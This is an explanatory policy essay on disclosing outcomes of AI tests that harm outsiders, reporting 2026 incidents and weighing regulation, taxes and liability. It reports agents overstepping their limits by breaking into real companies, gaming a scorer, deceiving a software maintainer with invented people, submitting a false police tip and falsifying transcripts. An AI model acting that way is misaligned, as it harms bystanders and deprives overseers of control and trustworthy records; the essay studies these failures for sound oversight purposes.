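# When AI developers should have to disclose the outcomes of tests that put bystanders at risk

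## What counts as an AI test that puts bystanders at risk, and what could be disclosed about it?

Outcome disclosure is a duty to tell a regulator, the people a test affected, rival developers or the public what happened in the test. In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters most for tests that can hurt people who are not taking part. Most AI tests cannot, because the developer runs a model on its own machines and scores the answers. But car companies also try out self-driving software on ordinary streets, and AI laboratories and government institutes sometimes give AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, such as browsing, writing code or sending messages) a live connection to the internet. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations. Whether testers should have to report such results matters for public safety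 and also for the pace of innovation, because a company that must share what it learns has less reason to pay for learning it.

### Tests and bystanders

A test is a trial run to learn how an AI system behaves. For example, a company might send a car with unfinished driving software through a city, with an employee at the wheel ready to take over. The employee and any passenger who signed up for the ride accepted the risks, but a cyclist in the next lane did not. The cyclist is a bystander, which means a person or organisation that a test can harm and that neither runs it nor agreed to take part.

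Bystanders to a test of AI agents can be on another continent. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge and let them use the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer and GitHub, the platform where this happened, were both bystanders to the test.

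Medical researchers have known about this problem for longer. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, gives two examples. The partner of a volunteer in a vaccine trial can catch the disease, and a visitor to a student residence that is testing recycled waste water faces a risk that only the residents agreed to. The committee avoided the word "bystander" because it suggests someone physically present, and "third party" because it may suggest someone who matters less. It chose "non-subjects" and counted only living individuals. That limit would leave out a good deal for AI, since an agent on the internet can damage a firm's systems without harming any individual.

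Bystanders differ from participants in that nobody asked for their consent. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines the "subject" of a real-world test as a person who participates in it, and also defines the subject's informed consent. None of its 68 definitions covers people whom a test endangers but who take no part in it. American medical rules have a similar gap. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out that when researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, the volunteers hear the risks and can refuse, but the rules set no specific limit on the risk to everyone else and do not require their consent.

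Economists call a harm an external cost, or externality, when it falls on other people and the party that caused it does not pay for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) applies the term to developers of advanced AI, who may impose severe and unpredictable costs on "unconsenting third parties". If a car company injures a cyclist during a trial and compensates her in full, she has still been harmed, but the cost is not external, because the company has paid it and will count it when planning the next trial. A firm that loses a database to an intruder during someone else's AI test cannot seek compensation if it does not know who ran the test, so secrecy alone can turn a harm into an external cost.

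### Why some tests leave the laboratory

Developers can avoid putting bystanders at risk by testing agents in a simulation. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gave agents errands to run among simulated businesses and mailboxes, then checked the state of each at the end. It looked beyond what the agent reported because a delivered email or a paid deposit is hard to take back. In a simulation, no real person or business receives the email or deposit, so nobody has to take it back.

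The AI Act draws the line in the same place, defining testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The definition also requires that the test be of the system's intended purpose, so it fits AISI's exercise awkwardly. AISI wanted to know whether a model could break into networks, and no developer sells a model for that purpose.

The tester's intention doesn't settle whether a test puts bystanders at risk, because what matters to them is what the system can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself. A misconfiguration on machines run by an outside partner had left the connection open. A definition that covered only deliberate live testing would have missed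 these cases.

Testers take this risk partly because simulations leave out difficulties found on real websites. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, on 144 live websites. WebArena, a well-known simulated test of the same kind of skill, has five sites. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the live tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, far below what the same models score in simulations. Those models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and the comparison is imperfect because the live tasks also required more form-filling. Still, some failures had causes that a simulation would probably have left out, such as real sites' defences against bots, which the agents repeatedly ran into.

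Developers also test in real settings to encounter rare situations, which is perhaps the main reason for cars. Streets contain hazards that the designers of a driving simulator did not think of. Cost is another reason. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), researchers gave agents harmless tasks, injected errors and watched what the agents did next. The researchers left the agents connected to real websites because they could not afford to host a full copy of the internet. After one run had consequences in the real world, they removed that site from their list of targets.

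AISI allowed open network access so that it could measure the model's full capability. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model that can do neither will look less dangerous in a test than it would be in an attacker's hands. If a developer then designs its safeguards around that underestimate, the public is exposed to the risk the test missed. This is a serious argument for live testing, but it does not justify live access in every test. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations, and after the incident it decided that staff must justify open access each time.

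Developers can also test agents on the live internet while shielding most outsiders. Zhang and colleagues had a person complete each task first and mark the one request to the website's server that would make it final, such as the request that places an order. A browser extension then let the agent do everything up to that request and blocked the request. When people ran the tasks to check the block, it worked on all 153. But the method works only where a single last step does the damage, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps or with payments they could not safely intercept. It would not work for an agent looking for a way into a network, because no one could mark a single final step beforehand.

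### Plans, methods and outcomes

A duty to disclose can cover a test's plan, its methods or its outcome, meaning what happened. The plan sets out beforehand what the tester intends to do. Under *Article 60* of the AI Act, a developer that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions must send the national regulator a plan that includes the aims, place, period, population and monitoring. The regulator has to approve the plan, but 30 days without a reply counts as approval where national law allows it. The methods are how the tester ran the test, such as which safety filters were on, what instructions the model was given, and who was watching and how closely.

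Plans come early enough to prevent harm, but they contain only what the tester knows. If Anthropic had filed a plan for the tests described above, it would have stated in good faith that the models had no internet access, and a regulator would have had little reason to object. Only the records of what the models did could correct that error.

Companies can often share their test methods with little harm to themselves. The click-blocking technique is useful to any careful tester, and publishing something like it reveals little about a company's product. Both the public and the company have more at stake in the disclosure of outcomes.

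Outcomes include successes as well as failures. A rival would pay to know that a car handled a hundred icy junctions without trouble, and could learn from failures what not to try. Some failures do harm. Others are near misses, which caused no harm but easily could have, such as a car braking half a metre short of a cyclist. AISI's July test produced several near misses. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting damage, but it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert.

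Near misses are easy to leave out of a reporting rule. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A car that stops half a metre short of a person causes none of these. Yet the same fault might kill someone on another day, and anyone who collects only reports of deaths will learn about it later than necessary. Government monitoring in other fields does capture near misses, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested.

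### Who hears about it

Bommasani and colleagues treat the choice of recipient as a separate decision from the choice of content. Four audiences matter for test outcomes.

A regulator that receives test results can compare reports from many developers and intervene, and it can keep trade secrets if its own security is good. The people affected can protect themselves, for example by changing a password or seeing a doctor, and can ask for compensation. Rivals can look for the same fault in their own tests, but they can also benefit from a result they didn't pay for. The public includes journalists, academics and customers, and Bommasani and colleagues would often give it priority because these outsiders are frequently the first to spot a technology's harms. But anything disclosed to the public also reaches rivals and criminals, so for specific security flaws they want the people who can repair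 the flaw to be told first.

Other proposals would give different information to different recipients. Under *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), only government would receive details of how a company builds and releases its models, while government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards. The two kinds of information overlap considerably, according to the paper, so they would not always be easy to separate. Even notifying the people affected is not always right. SACHRP allows that a notice may be impracticable or cause harm itself, and may be unnecessary if the exposure was trivial.

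The events of July 2026 show how much it matters who is told about a test's outcome. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a competitor, says this disclosure led it to start searching its own records on 23 July. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at that point had not noticed anything.

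The notices of 27 July let the victims close the holes and replace stolen passwords, but only OpenAI's public statement gave other developers a reason to change their tests. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, the platform could have made the same repairs, but Anthropic would not have been prompted to search, and its own victims might have found out later. This is a single case of voluntary disclosure, and the account of it is Anthropic's own. Anthropic also responded cautiously, whereas another company that reads about a competitor's success may rush to copy it, or cancel a test because it already has the answer.

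### Welfare

Economists compare such effects by adding them up. Welfare here means the gains to developers and users minus all the costs, including those that bystanders bear. Suppose a road trial costs a company £20,000 to run and yields knowledge worth £50,000 to it, but carries a one in a thousand chance of a crash that would do £40 million of harm to people outside the car. The company would not have to pay for that harm. The risk costs bystanders £40,000 on average. The company goes ahead because it makes a profit of £30,000, even though welfare falls by £10,000 on average.

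If the chance of a crash is instead one in four thousand, the average cost to bystanders drops to £10,000 and the same trial raises welfare by £20,000. A rule that deterred the company from testing would raise welfare at the higher risk but reduce it at the lower one, and the company's accounts would look the same in both cases.

Having to disclose outcomes can discourage companies from running tests. Disclosure takes staff time, exposes secrets and, above all, lets rivals wait for results that another company has paid for. Some of the tests that never happen would have led to better products, or to cars that are safer for nearby cyclists. But disclosure can also warn people in time to avoid harm and spare others from repeating dangerous tests. The policy question is when these benefits outweigh the lost innovation.

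## What harm have AI tests done to people and firms outside them?

In 2026, AI agents under test took passwords and data from real companies, ran malicious software on strangers' computers and sent a false murder tip to the police. No one has reported an injury or a destroyed system in any of the cases below. Much of the known harm fell on the people who had to investigate and clean up. Some victims did not learn for months that an agent had been in their systems.

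### Break-ins at companies

The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of an oversight by the benchmark's designers. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat to get a passing score.

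The agents took credentials and internal data from Hugging Face. Bright Defense's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Attacks Hugging Face* reports that, as of August, nobody had announced a financial loss or any tampering with public models, but Hugging Face was still checking whether partner or customer data had leaked. Hugging Face also had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* recounts that commercial AI models refused to examine the attack code, so Hugging Face switched to an open model it could run itself. Unless OpenAI paid for all this work, it was an external cost, even if the agents damaged nothing.

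Another group of break-ins involved a single contractor, Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for several AI companies. Its machines had the unintended internet connection in Anthropic's tests. In the most serious case, according to Anthropic, a model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The target was supposed to be fictional, but its name matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges such a clash in a scenario about a malicious employee, although the firm usually checks its invented names first.

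In another of the Anthropic cases, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

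Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such accidents, records that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, as well as Anthropic, got into real companies during tests Irregular ran for them. Google's Gemini entered three companies in May. Google said the model did no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

### An attack on a public software project

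AISI, by contrast, had deliberately opened the internet connection for its July test. It ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that it had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code into the software project. The agent sent people messages and files directly and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The person who came closest to being a victim was perhaps a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment to check. AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduces in part, reports that the agent briefly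 had access to that environment.

Bad test design partly explained the misbehaviour. In some runs AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI returned to the question in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic did its own assessment. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised a test. The answer matters to bystanders, because good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not protect them when a model mistakes a test for real work, or real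 work for something else.

### False forms and a probed website

In all of these security tests, the model had been told to attack something. Anthropic has also reported harm from much more ordinary tasks. In one exercise, it asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

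The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip could have wasted detectives' time and given a family false hope if it had been more convincing or the spam filter had been weaker.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others, including one where a model ran commands on an outside server and another where a model worked around a restriction to get data that its owner charged for. It also mentions government websites without naming them. Two people with knowledge of the events told the New York Times, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and none were processed. Anthropic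 judged that its cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair on the facts it gave, but it gave few, partly because the affected organisations had asked not to be named.

In October, AI agents targeted Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The case involved Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, and an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data.

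| Test | Outsiders affected | Known harm | Time until discovery | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking skill (July) | Hugging Face | Credentials and data taken; clean-up work | About a week or less | Hugging Face |
| AISI, hacking skill (July) | GitHub, software maintainers, a member of the public | No lasting harm found | Three days | AISI |
| Anthropic with Irregular, hacking skill (from January) | Outside organisations, in four break-ins | Credentials and data taken | Up to seven months | Anthropic |
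| Google with Irregular, hacking skill (May) | Three companies | None, according to Google | About two months or less | Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic, form submissions (tip in July) | Philadelphia police, US State Department | A false tip and 20 incomplete applications | 72 days for the tip | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs, alignment (October) | Epoch AI | No private data taken | Weeks at most | Epoch AI |

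### How long the testers took to notice

AISI noticed fastest, three days after the first unsanctioned action. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the test itself as it ran, so an agent had already spent much of those three days writing to strangers.

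OpenAI had suitable monitors but was not using them. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, monitors of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. There were earlier signs too. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's co-investigators, notes in a summary of their report that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

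Anthropic took the longest to find all of its break-ins. Its July search relied on AI agents to read the transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

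The false tip was less serious than a break-in, but Anthropic found it even later. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A small harm can grow if it is discovered late. The victims of Anthropic's April break-ins went about three months without knowing they had a vulnerability to fix, and anyone else could have exploited it in that time. The false tip did no such damage, but if the police had acted on it, they would not have known for 81 days that a machine had made it up.

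Both companies have since tightened their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The system then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Willison quotes a press report in which OpenAI's strategy chief said that, after a breach involving Medicare, the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run at once. These changes should shorten the delays, but only the companies can see how well they work.

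### Who chose to publish

Testers published some of these cases themselves. AISI first told GitHub and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI's account was public by 5 August, eight days after it discovered the problem. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins within a week of finding them.

Hugging Face had to go public before it knew who had attacked it. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had been inside its systems, but did not say whose agent it was or which model it used, according to Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software. OpenAI supplied that information five days later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have gone on treating the intrusion as a crime by an unknown attacker.

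Google knew in July about Gemini's three break-ins but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Its reason was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped by itself. In effect, Google treated successful break-ins as near misses that it could keep private. That is a defensible view of the harm, but other developers could have used the information in July, when they were checking their own tests for the same fault. Meta likewise confirmed a break-in by its model only after a news site, The Information, had reported it.

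In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. They had also found agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

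The most detailed outside investigation depended on the developer's consent. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. Greenblatt notes that the scope excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other compensation, and it praised the company for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also wrote that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

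### The cases nobody has counted

These cases are known because people found them and made them public. Nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed or undisclosed. This selection problem limits what the record can show about how often tests harm outsiders and how badly.

There is good evidence that the record is incomplete. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public logs of a web security service for traces of AI agents. They found activity dating back to at least 6 March, about two months before the OpenAI cases already reported, and three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. They linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the same group a week later, reported failed attempts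 on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archive. The group found no sign that agents had obtained anything not already public.

These researchers saw only activity that passed through services with public logs, and they could not always tell who was responsible. One case in *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by Transluce, the research organisation behind both reports, has the note "Model and operator unknown". It is also not always clear that a test was under way, although the difference hardly matters to the owner of the website. Some of the OpenAI activity took place during training, and some agents may have been doing ordinary work for a customer.

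The tests with known totals don't yield a rate that can be applied to other developers' tests either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but it counted failed attempts as well as successes, and it had given its agents internet access and a very hard task. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it counted only successful break-ins, and its total included every run where the model might have got online.

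Transcripts can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face case. All the falsifications it saw were small trials, and it did not find that agents had rewritten the original logs. Still, a developer that relies on transcripts to find incidents would miss one that an agent had hidden.

Data copying probably goes unrecorded more often than outages do, because a firm will notice when its website goes down but may not notice when an agent copies its data. Two of Anthropic's victims did not. The record is therefore better evidence that tests have rarely destroyed things than that they have rarely taken data. Developers also differ in how hard they look for incidents. Anthropic has a long list of known cases partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. METR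 has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants every company to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Until they do, a lack of reported incidents could mean either that a developer ran safer tests or that it did not check.

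## Why should the public have a say in how developers test?

Developers keep most of the gain from a risky test but bear only part of the harm, so they tend to take more risk than is good for society. Economists see this as a reason for public oversight. A government could tax risky tests, let victims sue, or require insurance or prior approval. Each option works only if the people in charge know certain facts about the tests, which the developer usually holds.

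### Why bystanders cannot make a deal

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle conflicts over harm to outsiders without the government stepping in, if bargaining is easy and everyone knows who has which rights. For example, smoke from a factory might dirty a laundry's sheets. If the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it to fit a filter. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory can pay for permission to pollute. Either way, the smoke continues only if it is worth more to the factory than it costs the laundry.

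The road trial described earlier shows why private bargaining fails for bystanders. The company stood to make £30,000, and the risk cost people outside the car £40,000 on average. In principle, those people could have paid the company £35,000 to call off the trial, leaving both sides better off. But in a city of 400,000 people, the risk cost each person only 10p. Nobody would organise a negotiation over 10p, and everyone would rather let their neighbours pay. Giving each resident a right to refuse would cause the opposite problem, because one person could block even a trial that did more good than harm.

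Bargaining is even harder when the test involves agents on the internet, because nobody knows beforehand who the bystanders will be. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, and the victims of Anthropic's April break-ins didn't know there was anything to bargain over.

A public authority can get around these obstacles by deciding once on behalf of everyone at risk. Some opponents of heavy regulation accept this part of the argument. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, but says that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the costs they impose on others.

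### What the developer knows

The authority will usually know less than the developer, which has the logs, the staff who built the system and knowledge of past accidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. Ball points out that regulators in complex technical fields also find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate.

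Governments seem to respond to this problem by doing more of the checking themselves. Stein and colleagues compared how nine high-risk industries organise their audits, and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, and companies' claims were sensitive or expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. Advanced AI looks more like aviation on these measures. But the comparison didn't measure whether public checks worked better.

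Developers are also unsure what a system will do, which is why they test it, and they may be too optimistic about the results.

### A model of testing when people disagree about the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out what a regulator should do in this situation. Their model has one developer, N households and two periods, the short run and the long run. Using the AI system is worth an amount u to a household, and the developer can charge that much for it. (The full model also lets the system harm its own users, which lowers the price they will pay.)

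Each user also causes a small harm, of expected size σ², to the developer and to each of the N households, including those that don't use the system. One more user therefore causes (N + 1)σ² of expected harm in total, and releasing the system raises welfare only if this is less than the benefit u. But an unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the system whenever σ² is less than u. With a million households, it would tolerate up to about a million times as much harm as it should.

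In the first period, the developer can test the system on a limited number of users, μ. The test produces information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee a result and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each additional user therefore adds less to the chance of learning something than the one before. Everyone sees the result. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everybody or withdraws it.

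A larger test is more likely to be informative, but it exposes the public to more harm. The best size for the test is κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ, where Λ is the expected benefit of the information, per household, divided by the net cost of adding one more person to the test. The developer's Λ is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm and is more confident that the test will bring good news. The developer therefore over-tests, meaning that it runs more or larger risky tests than would maximise welfare.

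For example, suppose there are a million households and the system is worth £10 per user in each period. It is either harmless or does £40 of harm per user, spread over the whole population. Society thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, while the developer thinks the chance is 10%. Let α be ½ and κ be a million, so that a test on 250,000 households has a 50% chance of giving an answer. Any answer it gives is correct, and both periods count equally.

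Each person in the test costs society £10 on average, because the expected harm is £20 and the benefit is £10. Finding out whether the system is safe is worth £5 million, because there is a 50% chance that it is, and releasing it would then be worth £10 million. So Λ is 0.5 and the best test has 62,500 users. It has a one in four chance of showing whether the system is safe and raises welfare by £625,000 on average. Without regulation, the developer would release the system to everyone in both periods, even after learning that it was harmful, and welfare would fall by £20 million on average.

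### Why taxes and charges miss the best outcome

The standard remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay an amount equal to the harm it causes others. The government can collect it in advance, based on the harm it expects, or afterward, based on the harm that occurred.

A charge for realised harm would work perfectly if the developer and society agreed about the risk. The developer would expect to pay £20 per user and would choose a test of 62,500 people. But the optimistic developer in this example expects to pay only £4 per user. It can sell the system for £10, so it releases the system to everyone immediately. By society's estimate, this costs £10 million in the first period. The release reveals whether the system is harmful, and the developer will withdraw a harmful system to avoid the charge, so the second period brings a gain of £5 million. Overall, welfare falls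 by £5 million.

A tax on expected harm works better. The regulator uses its own estimate of the harm and collects £20 per user in advance, so the developer can no longer underestimate what it will owe. It will not release an untested system at a loss. But the developer still overestimates the value of a test, because it expects good news 90% of the time. It therefore tests the system on 202,500 people, more than three times the best number, which reduces the gain in welfare to £225,000.

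In theory, the regulator could add a surcharge to offset this extra enthusiasm. But it would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and a developer that had to declare its beliefs would understate its optimism to pay less. If the regulator instead set one rate for all developers, it would have to base the rate on their average optimism, which would make it wrong for most of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that two-stage approval solves the problem. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the test to a set number of users, here 62,500. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because even the most cautious developer in the model wants to test on at least that many. The regulator then looks at the results and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

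| Rule | Households exposed in the first period | Average change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | −£20 million |
| Charge for realised harm | 1,000,000 | −£5 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 202,500 | +£225,000 |
| Two-stage approval | 62,500 | +£625,000 |

A tax can match this outcome if it takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the ideal test size, but such a tax is effectively a limit on test size.

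### How far the result can be trusted

The ranking in the table depends on society's estimate of the risk being right. If the developer is correct and the risk is only 10%, immediate release would raise welfare by £15 million, and two-stage approval would raise it by only about £2.6 million. Guerreiro and colleagues call it "natural" to assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else, but they don't measure whether they are. They do show that experts disagree, though a regulator couldn't tell from this whom to believe. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as overblown.

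The model also fits some tests better than others. It treats a test as a limited release to paying customers, but a hacking test has no customers. A regulator could instead limit the number of runs or the amount of internet access, but it would have no formula for choosing the limit. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility of developers copying a rival's results or waiting for them.

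Guerreiro and colleagues add that companies may capture the regulator, that harm is hard to measure and that the cost of compliance could stifle innovation. Speed is probably an obstacle too, since OpenAI's July test alone involved tens of thousands of agents. A regulator could realistically approve types of test but not every run.

### Combining approval with liability

Governments rarely rely on a single regulatory tool. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to combine approval before a product launches, orders to withdraw it later, and liability (a legal duty to pay for harm). In the paper's model, a firm pays for research and gradually learns whether its product is good or bad. It then abandons the product or launches it, and evidence keeps accumulating after a launch.

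The best combination of liability, approval and withdrawal depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, liability alone is enough, because the firm receives every gain and pays for every loss. If some of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the firm too cautious, so the regulator should rely on approval and withdrawal, with partial liability to discourage excessive research. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm already has too little reason to do research, so the government should drop liability and make approval easier.

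Governments roughly follow this pattern. Ordinary consumer goods need little prior approval, but their makers face many lawsuits. Medicines go through strict trials, but their makers face fewer lawsuits, and during the COVID-19 pandemic several governments protected vaccine companies from legal claims. Aircraft are somewhere in between, and outside scrutiny of their designs can become weak. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 government audit which found that one American manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

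Applying this model to AI tests takes some care, because it assumes that research costs the firm money and that harm begins only at launch. "Excessive" research in the model therefore means money wasted on doubtful products. A live AI test exposes bystanders straight away, which makes it more like a launch, so a government would need a stronger reason to waive liability for it. Such a reason may sometimes exist when a test teaches the whole industry how to contain its agents, because the test then benefits many people who did not pay for it. A test that gets a product to market sooner mainly benefits the developer, so liability suits it better.

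### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability has an advantage over approval because it leaves the decision to the developer, who knows the most about the test, and doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong. Ball also credits the courts with adapting to harms as they appear, whereas legislators might have written rules for imaginary ones.

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company with £1 billion in assets plans a test with a one in 10,000 chance of causing £50 billion of harm. The expected harm to outsiders is £5 million. The company's own expected loss is at most £100,000, because it can lose only its £1 billion, so it would run the test for a gain of £200,000. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a charge for realised harm fails when there is a cap on what the developer can pay, even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Two-stage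 approval still works, because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of this gap. An insurer that might have to pay £10 billion would charge a premium to match and would probably ask how the company ran its tests. But insurers need to estimate their losses. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance or even to find it, because nobody could predict what the courts would award. An insurer covering AI tests today would have few past claims to work from.

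Liability is also weaker when harm is hard to trace. If victims can identify the tester in only one case out of four, the company will expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm it does. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by four, but only if it knew how many cases had gone undetected. Henry and colleagues cite work by the legal economist Steven Shavell showing that it is better to combine liability with regulation when those who cause harm can escape a lawsuit.

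Courts are also slow and expensive. According to Ball, the vast majority of American injury and damage claims are dismissed or settled, so courts rarely establish the facts or set a precedent. Only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, concludes that liability cannot prevent all harms because it applies only after harm has occurred, and that regulation has to complement it.

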